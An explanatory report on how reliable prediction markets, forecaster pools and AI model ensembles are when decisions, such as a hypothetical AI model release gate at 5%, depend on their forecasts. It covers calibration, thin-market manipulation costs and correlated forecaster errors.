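# How reliable aggregated forecasts must be when AI-gated decisions depend on them

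## Aggregated forecasts and the decisions that depend on them

An aggregated forecast is a single probability that combines many judgments about whether an event will happen. The judgments may come from traders in a prediction market, people who each state a probability, or several AI models answering the same question.

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system for making decisions by using markets to judge whether policies deliver what they promise. A 2026 essay in Asterisk by the head of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, finds that this hope is mostly unfulfilled. The exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars a month, but about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting. The essay finds few signs that anyone acts on the prices, except in monitoring wars and similar risks. In disaster relief, however, forecasts already trigger the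 release of money under rules that people wrote months earlier, and AI models produce some of those forecasts.

### From trades to a probability

The basic contract in a prediction market pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose it costs 5 cents. Someone who thinks the event has an 8% chance expects the contract to pay 8 cents on average, so she expects to gain by buying. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% expects to gain by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until it settles where the two sides balance.

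Whether that resting point deserves the name of probability is a fair question, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered it with a small model. They assumed that doubling one's wealth is worth the same to rich and poor (economists call this log utility). A trader with wealth w who believes the chance is q, and who faces a price p, then wants to buy

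w(q − p) / p(1 − p)

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases must equal sales, so these amounts add up to zero across all traders, and that happens only when p equals the average of everyone's q, weighted by wealth. The weights matter. If a trader with $9,000 believes 2% and a trader with $1,000 believes 32%, the price is 5 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is 17%.

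The economist Charles Manski had objected that under other assumptions the price can differ widely from traders' average belief. Traders who are indifferent to risk stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. A price of 33 cents then marks the 67th percentile of beliefs, which can be far from the average, and a price of 5 cents marks the 95th, meaning that 95% of traders think the event less likely than the price implies. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that if traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and their beliefs are not too scattered, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is widest near $0 and $1, however, and an error of one point matters much more at 5%, where it is a fifth of the forecast, than at 50%.

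Some prediction markets, including Polymarket, match traders through an order book, which lists everyone's standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). If one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange takes the combined $1 and issues a Yes token to the first and a No token to the second. Whoever turns out to be right collects the $1. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask as the probability, so a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents appear as 37%, even if nobody has traded at that price. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site shows the last trade price instead. The midpoint can mislead at low prices. A bid of 1 cent and an ask of 9 cents appear as 5%, and a new bid of 3 cents raises the display to 6% without any trade.

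The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it by formula as people buy. Nobody has to wait for a counterparty, which helps when there are few traders. Somebody must fund the program, and the size of that fund determines how far a given bet moves the price. Manifold Markets' *What is the liquidity pool?* puts the rule for its play-money site plainly: the greater the liquidity, the harder it is to shift the probability. (The formula, and what it costs to push a price by five points, belong to the discussion of thin markets.)

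### Pools and ensembles

A forecaster pool involves no trading. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users enter probabilities directly, and the site takes the median, giving more weight to recent entries. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, each user receives a score designed to make honest forecasting the best strategy, an incentive that profit and loss provide in a market.

The choice of average can determine a decision. If five forecasters give 2%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 30%, their median is 4% and their mean is 8.6%. A rule that requires action above 5% would then trigger if it used the mean but not if it used the median. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the forecaster who gave 30% is confused or is the only one who has read the relevant document.

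AI models allow more elaborate combinations, because a developer can run them as often as the budget permits. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes a system that makes ten separate forecasts of the same question, each with its own web searches. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among the ten, searches for evidence that might settle them, and replaces the plain average only if it has high confidence in its revision. Finally, a statistical correction multiplies the log-odds of the forecast, ln(p/(1 − p)), by √3, about 1.73, which pushes every probability away from 50%. The designers added this step because their models' raw forecasts tended to be too close to 50%. The effect is large at low probabilities. A raw forecast of 8% becomes about 1.4%, and a raw forecast must exceed about 15% for the corrected one to exceed 5%.

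Other ensembles combine different models. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used past questions to learn how to weight each model. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, they found a pair of weaker models that matched or beat the strongest single one. Adding more models did not consistently help. A likely reason, given in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), is that the gain depends on how different the models' errors are, so a weak model with unusual errors can contribute more than a strong one that makes the same errors as the others.

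### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check a source's 5% forecasts, an evaluator collects all of them and counts how many of the events happened. If there are 200 forecasts, about 10 of the events should have happened. If 20 happened, the source's 5% has in practice meant 10%.

The Brier score measures the error of the forecasts themselves. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the forecasts are 70%, 20% and 5% and only the first event happens, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.0025, and the score is 0.044. If the 5% event had happened too, its squared error would have been 0.9025 and the score 0.344. On 498 questions from the public test set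 ForecastBench, *AIA Forecaster* reports a score of 0.1182 for a single run of its model and 0.1140 for the mean of ten runs. For a survey of the general public, the median answer scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586.

A source can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Of the six subject areas on Kalshi, politics had the best Brier score, 0.119, but by far the worst calibration, with prices off by nearly 12 percentage points on average. Political prices did very well at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, but they were too close to 50%. Conversely, if 4% of an AI developer's releases lead to a serious incident, a forecaster who answers 4% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in telling a dangerous release from a safe one.

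That constructed forecaster illustrates a more general problem, which is that calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, while a decision usually rests on one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred events, half with a true chance of 1% and half with a true chance of 9%. About five of the events should happen, so the forecasts will look well calibrated even though each was off by four percentage points.

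Real markets contain mixtures of this kind. Le estimated that Kalshi contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. Le measured calibration with a slope, the number by which a price's log-odds must be multiplied to fit the outcomes; 1 is ideal. For political contracts one to three hours before the market closed, the average slope was almost ideal, at 0.93, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The slope was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College and −0.14 for contracts on the Biden administration, where higher prices went with slightly fewer payouts. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found across 23 million Kalshi sports trades that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration as expiry approached.

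Depending on the method used to estimate it, the true chance behind a 5-cent price can be above or below 5%. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95, so that evidence stops just where a 5% rule would operate. If Le's average slope for prices more than a month ahead, 1.32, held that far down, a 5-cent price would imply a chance of about 2%. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) does cover the low end, using 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, which would put the chance at about 4% if the loss were spread evenly over that range. But that loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers grouped related contracts by event and counted each event once, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar, which would put the chance at about 5.2%.

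A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was reliable. The *Asterisk* essay describes a Kalshi contract on whether Germany would pass 35,000 COVID cases in a week of December 2021. The contract traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out. But events priced at 3% should happen about three times in a hundred. A better reason to distrust the markets in that series is that they drew about $8,000 each.

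### Gates

A gate is a rule that triggers, releases or blocks an action when a forecast crosses a set value. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) runs some clear examples. For each country, it agrees in advance on a forecast threshold, a plan and a sum of money. CERF (2025) reports paying out $147 million this way across 15 countries since 2020.

Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, shows how a gate differs from a forecast that only informs people. Cuba's plan had a gate, so it took effect on 24 October, within four minutes of the forecasts reaching the thresholds, and released $4 million five days before landfall. The fund had no gate for Jamaica. UN analysts flagged the danger on 23 October and the fund put the country on a watchlist, but it allocated its $4 million only after the storm had struck on the 28th. Google describes a similar informing role for its AI weather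 model, which the US National Hurricane Center used that season. The model predicted the Jamaican landfall five days ahead, and the meteorologists were free to weigh it against everything else they knew.

Acting early on a forecast can send help to the wrong places. During Cyclone Freddy in Mozambique, the charity GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages because forecasts showed dangerous river levels. Severe floods never reached those villages, but they did reach others nearby that the charity had not enrolled. A cash transfer still helps a poor household if no flood comes, but many other actions that might be gated on a forecast would have no benefit if the forecast were wrong.

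In an AI-gated decision, AI models make the forecast, carry out the action that depends on it, or both. Nigeria has had partial cases of AI making the forecast and people carrying out the action. The flood plan for Adamawa State, which unlocked $7 million in September 2025, uses both the Global Flood Awareness System, a hydrological forecasting service, and Google's AI-based Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). The threshold was a river flow, not a probability. WFP, the UN's food agency, records that the Global Flood Awareness System forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days, so AI alone did not trigger the release of the money. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes a looser arrangement in Kogi State. Payments were due once Flood Hub data implied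 that 20% of a community's area would flood, but staff checked the forecasts every day against what residents saw of the river, and they paused payments in two wards to sort out identity checks.

AI can also be what acts on the forecast, as when a software agent halts a product launch because a market price has crossed a threshold. If an ensemble of models also produces the forecast, the agent can act without anyone looking at the number. A person reading "5%" might notice that the last trade was a week old, or that the bid was 1 cent and the ask was 9 cents. An automated gate uses only the inputs its designers gave it, so its rule has to account for any doubt about the forecast in advance.

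### A release gate at 5%

From here on, this report uses one invented example, which is not based on any real company's policy. An AI developer has a new model ready and adopts a gate, a rule that it will hold back the release if the forecast chance of a serious incident within 90 days exceeds 5%. The forecast may come from a market, a pool of forecasters or an ensemble of AI models. The 5% threshold is chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

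The rule contains two separate judgments. The first is the action threshold, which is how probable an incident must be before holding the model back is better than releasing it. This threshold depends on how bad an incident would be compared with a needless delay, and a later section derives the 5% from that comparison. The second is the evidentiary requirement, which is how accurate and how hard to manipulate the forecast must be before the gate may rely on it at all. A 4% forecast from a busy market with a long record and one from three colleagues are both below the threshold, but the developer has much less reason to act on the colleagues' forecast.

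The developer can get either judgment wrong while getting the other right. It might set the 5% threshold carefully but then apply it to a market where a few hundred dollars can move the price from 7% to 4%. Or it might have an excellent forecast of 4% and release the model, when the possible damage was so large that even a 1% risk should have stopped the release.

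## Thin markets: accuracy and the cost of moving the price

A market is thin when it has so few traders, or so little money on offer, that a small trade moves the price a lot, as when a few hundred dollars can move a release market from 7% to 4%. Analysts measure thinness in several ways. Volume is the money traders have exchanged since the market opened. The number of accounts is used as an estimate of the number of traders. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. Depth is the money a trader needs to move the price by a given amount, here usually five percentage points.

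A market can look thick on one measure and thin on another. Volume measures past trading, so a market that traded $1 million last month may have almost no standing offers today. The spread covers only the best offer on each side. If someone bids 4 cents for a single contract and someone else asks 5 cents for one, the spread is one cent, but anyone can remove the lowest ask by spending 5 cents. Depth, the amount of money on offer near the current price, comes closest to measuring how hard a market is to manipulate, but traders can cancel their offers at any moment. *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, a checklist for reporting market prices, therefore suggests averaging the money on offer within five cents of the midpoint, sampled hourly over a day.

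A deep market can also have a stale price. Bellwether's *How We Built a Trustworthy Price*, which describes a dashboard run by Andrew Hall and Elliot Paschal, compares two markets. One has $500,000 of standing offers but has not traded for eight hours. The other traded 30 seconds ago and costs $800 to move.

Raw counts of trading volume and accounts can mislead. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, collected 1.2 billion Polymarket trades with a recorded volume of $60.9 billion. After they removed entries created by the platform's own routing addresses, $28.6 billion remained. One person can also trade through several accounts. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a French trader, known as Théo, who bet on Donald Trump's victory in 2024 through four Polymarket accounts and at one point held more than 20% of the Yes contracts.

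### What it costs to push a price

Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, also devised a widely known formula for automated market makers, the logarithmic market scoring rule. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) lists it among the mechanisms of earlier exchanges, in contrast to Polymarket's order book. The program counts the Yes contracts (y) and No contracts (n) that it has sold, and sets the price of Yes at

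e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where b is a number that the market's sponsor chooses. It also keeps a running total, b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), and each buyer pays the amount by which her purchase raises that total. If she buys only Yes contracts, n stays the same, and the sum inside the logarithm grows in proportion to 1/(1 − price). Raising the price from p to q therefore costs

b ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

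Raising the price from 50% to 55% costs a trader b ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.105b. If b is 1,000, the trader spends about $105 and gets about 201 contracts at an average of 52.5 cents each. To lower the price from p to q, the trader buys No contracts, which costs b ln(p/q).

| Price move | She buys | Outlay if b = 1,000 | Contracts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | Yes | $105 | 201 |
| 90% to 95% | Yes | $693 | 747 |
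| 4% to 6% | Yes | $21 | 427 |
| 7% to 4% | No | $560 | 591 |

The last two rows matter for the release gate. A rival who wants to block a release needs $21 to push the price from 4% to above the 5% threshold. An employee who wants to ship a model when the price is 7% needs $560 to lower the price enough. The difference is mostly because Yes contracts are cheap at these prices and No contracts are expensive. The employee would not necessarily lose the $560, since the No contracts would return $591 if no incident occurred.

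A sponsor can make both pushes more expensive by raising b, but it then risks more of its own money. The developer would have to set b to about 475,000 to make the push from 4% to 6% cost $10,000. If the market opens at 5% and no incident occurs, the developer can lose at most about $24,000 to the traders. If an incident occurs after traders have driven the price close to $1, it can lose about $1.4 million.

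In an order book, the cost of raising the price is the total cost of the offers a trader must buy to get there, rather than the output of a formula. Hall's *When Predictions Become News* (2025) examines the Kalshi contract on JD Vance winning the next presidential election. One afternoon in December 2025, a trader would have had to spend a little over $30,000 to buy every contract on offer from 30 to 33 cents. In an automated market maker, b would have to be about 685,000 for the same move to cost as much. Kalshi's contract on the 2028 Senate race in Ohio had a much wider spread and far fewer contracts on offer, and Hall judged that moving its price a long way would be quite cheap.

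### How thin current markets are

Hall and Paschal collected the political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to find out how many resemble the Vance contract. For each one, their program simulates larger and larger orders against the standing offers until the price moves five cents. If both exchanges list the question, the program uses the lower cost, because a manipulator has to move only one price to produce a misleading headline. The dashboard labels a market "reportable" if its price is expensive to move and "fragile" if it is cheap to move.

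Only 1.3% of the contracts were reportable, according to Hall's *Building the truth machine* (2026). The essay gives no dollar figure for "expensive", so the percentage doesn't show how strict the standard for reportable is. Hall also cautions that the costs of moving prices are estimates, since some traders have automated orders ready that don't appear in the order book.

The typical spread in these markets was more than 20% of the midpoint price. For a contract near 50 cents, that is a very wide gap of at least 10 cents. At low prices, even the narrowest possible spread can be that large a percentage. Where prices move in whole cents, the tightest possible quote around 4.5% is a bid of 4 cents and an ask of 5, a gap of 22% of the midpoint. A developer whose threshold is 5% would learn more from the dollar cost of moving the price than from the percentage spread.

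Hall cites whether New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, will raise corporate taxes before 2027 as a question that matters to businesses, but the Kalshi contract on it had drawn less than $30,000 in total. Money is also split between the two exchanges. Of 1,826 active US election events, only 18% appeared on both.

The congressional elections of November 2026 drew more attention, but most of their markets were thin too. In *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), the non-profit Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 7,466 markets on Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket's separate US exchange, using data up to 10 August. Traders had bet $133 million, already more than in the whole 2024 cycle. That averages almost $18,000 a market, but on Kalshi, 50 of the 470 races had 95% of the volume.

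According to the briefing, 87% of markets had less than $10,000 of volume. (The press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, uses the same figure for a broader group that includes busier markets with few traders.) In 69% of the markets below $10,000 that had current order books, $100 was enough to move the price by five cents or more. The same amount would also move the price by about five cents in the automated market maker above, with b at 1,000 and a starting price of 50%.

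Only Polymarket's main exchange has public records of who trades. There, 80% of the congressional markets had 100 or fewer wallets (the blockchain accounts people trade through), and only ten had 1,000 or more. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume. Ten wallets accounted for 17%, and between them were used to bet on 426 of the 470 races. A developer who treats several of these prices as independent opinions may be relying on the same few traders each time.

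Trading is thin outside elections too. Across 210,608 Kalshi contracts on subjects from sport to weather, Le found a median of 47 trades per contract. A market on whether one company's new model will cause a serious incident would probably be closer to that median than to the Vance contract.

### Whether thin markets are less accurate

Busier markets may not forecast better, even though more people have had a chance to correct the price. The best-known evidence comes from Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, who studied more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Traders had exchanged over $2 billion in these markets. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that 93% of markets on PredictIt "correctly predicted outcomes better than chance", against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.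 PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. Polymarket, the largest exchange, had no limit.

Part of this gap comes from the questions each exchange listed. Polymarket and, to a lesser extent, Kalshi offered many niche contracts, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he would use a particular word in a speech, and those were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang controlled for question type, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

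The accuracy measure seems to count a market as correct if its price was on the right side of 50%, so a perfectly calibrated set of contracts at 67 cents would be correct only 67% of the time. Jack Such, who leads Kalshi's media relations, made a similar objection. He told DL News that the proper test is calibration, and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" on this test. That claim is hard to reconcile with the poor calibration that Le found in Kalshi's political contracts. But Such's objection to the measure is fair, especially for low probabilities. If 5% of a set of events happen, an exchange that priced every one of them at 45 cents would be "correct" 95% of the time.

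Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. He was struck that prices for the same outcome differed between exchanges and that their daily changes were largely unrelated, as if traders were reacting to one another more than to political news. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris win and a Trump win did not add up to $1. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended to reverse the next. Such a swing could trigger a gate that relies on one exchange's price at a single moment, even if nobody was trying to manipulate that price.

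Bellwether examined order books from about 3,000 resolved markets on Polymarket and Kalshi and found that markets with tighter spreads were not systematically more accurate. Depth had even less connection with accuracy. Qin and Yang, by contrast, found that wider spreads went with more accurate forecasts across 1,019 Polymarket markets. Each extra cent of spread was associated with a Brier score about 0.04 lower (lower is better), while the number of trades made no difference. They attribute the spread result to selection, arguing that wide spreads put off casual traders and leave specialised questions to specialists. That may be right, but their regression has no measure of who was trading or how hard each question was.

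A third data set tends to support the intuitive answer. *OpenMarket* (2026) covers Polymarket contracts on whether a price on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance will go up or down. The Brier score was about 0.162 when the spread was at its minimum of one cent, and about 0.185 when the spread was wider. These contracts are much more alike than a mixture of elections and speeches, so the comparison is cleaner in one respect. But spreads may widen when the outcome is most uncertain, and the Brier score would then be worse even if the traders made no mistakes.

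None of these researchers assigned depth at random, so we can't infer from their results what would happen if a sponsor added money to a given market. The results do show that a developer can't judge accuracy from volume or depth alone. A large trade doesn't guarantee a well-informed price either. Le found that in Kalshi's political markets, prices were less well calibrated for trades of more than 100 contracts than for single-contract trades, with calibration slopes of 1.74 and 1.19 respectively (1 is ideal). There was no such gap in sport, and the gap on Polymarket was not robust.

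Time to expiry is more clearly related to calibration. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 resolved Polymarket markets, found that prices were too close to 50% in every subject area and that the bias was worse at longer horizons. The results for two of the time bands were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for related contracts on the same event. Le's slopes for prices more than a month before the close also varied widely by subject, from 1.73 in politics to 1.20 in finance and 0.96 in entertainment. If those slopes held at 5 cents and there were no other bias, a 5-cent price would imply a chance of about 0.6% in politics and 5.6% in entertainment.

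This is a problem for the release gate, because the developer needs the price about 90 days before the question closes. Much of the evidence that markets are accurate comes from prices taken far later. Hall and Paschal's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, for example, reports a Brier score of 0.08 for prices one day before an election. Le's six subjects also don't include AI incidents, so the developer has no established correction to apply to its 5%.

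### Three traders and a complicated question

Field data can't show what traders knew, so it is hard to tell whether a poor price comes from poor information or poor aggregation. In a laboratory, researchers hand out the information themselves. Healy, Linardi and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Markets*, compared a double auction, in which traders post offers to buy and sell, with three other ways of combining the knowledge of a few people. *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (2008), an earlier presentation of the work, gives the design and figures.

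Caltech undergraduates took part in groups of three and earned about $35 each. In the simple version, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with a 40% chance. Each student saw a few flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to estimate the chance that a further flip would be heads. In the complex version, there were three coins in an unknown order, two of them correlated, and the group had to estimate the probabilities of all eight possible results. Each group used two methods for eight rounds each.

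The main alternative to the auction was an iterated poll. Over five rounds, each student stated a probability for every result, saw the group's average, and revised. The experimenters then paid all three students according to how accurate the final average was, so nobody could gain by misleading the others. The third method was Hanson's scoring rule, and the fourth was a pari-mutuel pool, the system used at racetracks.

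The researchers measured error as the distance between the group's final probabilities and those that someone who had seen all the flips would calculate. With one coin, the auction (0.262) and the poll (0.266) did about equally well. With three coins, the auction's error was 0.696 and the poll's was 0.418, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Hanson's rule (0.527) and the pari-mutuel pool (0.605) fell between them.

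Healy and colleagues suggest several reasons. The three traders in an auction made 2.6 trades a minute with eight contracts, down from 5 with two, and 46% of the trades were in the two most active contracts. Fourteen auction traders first moved the price away from the full-information answer and later back towards it, which suggests bluffing; only three people did this in the poll. Averaging also reduced the effect of one confused person, whereas under Hanson's rule the last person to move set the final answer.

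The experimenters subsidised the poll and Hanson's rule, at about 35 cents per person per round in the complex version, while auction traders could win money only from one another. This gave the poll an advantage that a real sponsor would have to pay for. Even so, the poll was not good in absolute terms. In the complex version it beat the "informed" prior, roughly what one could work out before seeing any flips, in 31% of rounds, and the auction never beat that prior.

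A single yes-or-no contract on a serious incident looks more like the one-coin version, so these results give the developer no reason to prefer a poll for it. If the developer listed eight contracts, one for each combination of a cyberattack, a data leak and a fraud happening or not, and relied on three knowledgeable colleagues to trade them, the three-coin result would be a reason to consider a poll.

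### A correct price can be cheap to move

Hall and Paschal found no connection between depth and accuracy, but kept depth as a measure of integrity, Bellwether's term for how hard a price is to push. Integrity is separate from accuracy. A market with five well-informed traders may correctly stand at 7%, yet $560 may be enough to move it to 4%. A market may also be too deep for anyone to push and still be wrong because its many traders share a mistake.

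An inaccurate market and a fragile one need different remedies. If prices are consistently too close to 50%, a developer with enough past outcomes can estimate the bias and correct for it. Past outcomes help much less with fragility, because a thin market's good record may date from a time when nobody had a reason to interfere. Once a product launch depends on the price, somebody has a reason, and the record comes from conditions that no longer hold.

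One partial defence is to average prices over time instead of using the latest one. Bellwether pools trades from Polymarket and Kalshi and weights each trade by its size. If 40,000 contracts trade at 58 cents on Polymarket and 5,000 at 35 cents on Kalshi, the average is 55.4 cents. The window is normally six hours, but it expands to 12 or 24 hours if there have been fewer than ten trades.

Such an average reduces the effect of a brief push in a busy market, where honest trades outweigh the manipulator's, but in a thin market her own trades can dominate. Suppose other traders exchange 500 contracts at 7 cents during the window, and she then sells 1,500 at 4 cents to buyers who think the price is low. The average falls to 4.75 cents, and the gate lets the release go ahead. She puts up about $1,440 and will recover most or all of it if no incident occurs.

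## Small forecaster pools and shared errors

A forecaster pool has no order book, so nobody can move its forecast by trading. A developer setting up a pool for its release gate is more likely to worry about having only five or ten knowledgeable people to ask. The benefit of asking more people depends mostly on whether they make the same mistakes.

### Why averaging stops helping

Suppose the best forecast anyone could make from the available evidence is 7%. If one person says 4% and another says 10%, their average is 7%, because the two errors cancel. If they say 8% and 10%, both are too high, so the errors don't cancel and the average is 9%.

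People tend to underestimate how much errors cancel when forecasts are averaged. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an early version of a paper they published in 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick described five imaginary forecasters of film attendance whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. They asked 96 adults how far off the average of the five forecasts would be. Sixty-seven answered 30, which would be true only if no errors ever cancelled.

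To see where the benefit ends, call each forecaster's error the difference between her forecast and the right probability. Assume that errors average zero over many questions, that each forecaster's error has variance s², and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Taking the mean divides the sum by n and its variance by n², so

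variance of the mean = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n = rs² + (1 − r)s²/n.

Only the last term shrinks as the pool grows. The term rs² is the shared part of the error, and it stays the same whether the pool has ten members or ten thousand. For independent forecasters the variance would be s²/n, so a correlated pool is as precise as an independent pool of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

members. This is the effective number of forecasters, and it can never exceed 1/r.

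| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If each forecaster is typically off by four percentage points and r is 0.3, the mean of ten forecasts is typically off by 2.4 points, the mean of thirty by 2.3, and the mean of an unlimited number by 2.2. If the ten forecasters were independent, their mean would typically be off by 1.3 points. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". The problem is worse for AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between models, at which three models count as about 1.2 independent ones by this formula (the paper gives 1.3).

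An effective number is an average over questions, so it can hide large differences between them. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), a paper on decisions by groups of agents, considers agents who sometimes all copy one common signal and otherwise judge independently. If thirty forecasters did this on 30% of questions, every pair would have a correlation of 0.3 and the effective number would be 3.1. But the developer would have thirty independent opinions on some releases and only one on others, perhaps without knowing which was which.

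The derivation also assumed that errors average zero. If the forecasters all err in the same direction, by an average of b, the pool's expected squared error rises by b², and averaging doesn't reduce this added error. Real pools seem to have this problem. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) examines the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict US economic indicators. The average forecast beat most of the individual economists less than 70% of the time, whereas the average of a simulated crowd of unbiased forecasters beat most of its members almost every time.

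Experts' errors are correlated in many fields. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, give sports predictions, sales forecasts and doctors' estimates of survival in intensive care as examples, and cite similar data, education and training as likely reasons. Colleagues at an AI developer may be an extreme case, since they have read the same internal test results and probably discussed them with each other.

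### Pool size on Metaculus

Metaculus allows a rough test of the effect of pool size, because some of its questions attract far more forecasters than others. In Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon scored the community median on 626 yes-or-no questions with horizons of less than a year, a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, so the data are also consistent with no improvement.

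Questions with two to seven forecasters averaged 0.196, those with 23 to 31 averaged 0.174, and those with 91 to 127 averaged 0.133. Only 25 questions had fewer than 12 forecasters, which makes the evidence weakest for the pool sizes a developer is likely to have. (The question counts in Dillon's table add up to 825, not 626, and he doesn't explain the difference.)

Popular questions may also be easier, and so score well however many people answer them. Dillon therefore followed individual questions as they gained forecasters. Across 163 questions, the score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. He concluded that he would now trust a forecast from ten people about as much as one from thirty.

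Under the formula above, going from two forecasters to eight should improve the score of their mean four times as much as going from eight to 32, whatever the value of r. Dillon's improvements were 0.039 and 0.018, a ratio of about two. Part of the second improvement probably came from news, since the 32nd forecaster arrives after the eighth and may know more. Metaculus also uses a median that favours recent forecasts, so we shouldn't expect an exact match.

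Resampling accounts better for differences in question difficulty, if the analyst has each person's forecasts. From the 200 people who answered a question, for example, she draws five at random, scores their median forecast, and repeats this thousands of times, then does the same with samples of ten, twenty and fifty. On Metaculus questions with at least 150 forecasters, the average score keeps improving as the samples grow, but the score depends much less on which people are drawn once a sample has about thirty. This method, too, probably exaggerates the benefit of larger pools, because a sample of five often misses the most recent forecasts.

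All of these results have the same limitation for the release gate, which is that they could miss an error that changes the decision. If the forecast were 4% when the right figure was 8%, the developer would release a model it meant to hold back. But that error adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, less than a seventh of what Dillon associated with one doubling, so it would hardly show up in his data. His clearest results also came after he had excluded questions with forecasts below 10% or above 90%.

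Dillon also looked for herding, since users who copy the existing median would add nothing. He found little sign of it, as the middle half of the forecasts spanned 19 percentage points with two forecasters and 21 points with 32 forecasters. That spread is evidence against copying but doesn't rule out other shared errors, because people who have all read the same misleading article can still scatter widely around the wrong number. Collecting forecasts privately before anyone sees the others is safer. Davis-Stober and colleagues (2014) note in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that seeing one another's predictions makes people's answers more correlated and can make the crowd less accurate.

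### Choosing better forecasters

Recruiting better forecasters may improve a small pool more than recruiting extra ones. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that the advantage of elite crowds over less skilled ones was much larger than the difference between prediction markets and polls. *Wanted*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes DAGGRE, a forecasting system in which a few dozen of the thousands of participants supplied most of the value.

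It is hard to know in advance which forecasters are good. In early 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. In the next six months, according to Mannes and colleagues, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. They suggest ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the top few, which only requires telling better forecasters from worse ones. They tested this on nearly 1,400 people's estimates in laboratory studies and on about 28,000 economic forecasts. Groups of three to six consistently beat the top-ranked person and did at least as well as the whole panel. Their 2014 rule of thumb is to average the top five.

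Olsson and Loveday tried several selection methods on American and European economic forecasts from 1999 to 2013. When they ranked forecasters on the previous year, the selected group's mean squared error was on average 16% lower than the whole crowd's, but when they used everyone's full history, it was 1% higher. Perhaps skill fades, or economies change so much that older results do little to predict accuracy on new questions.

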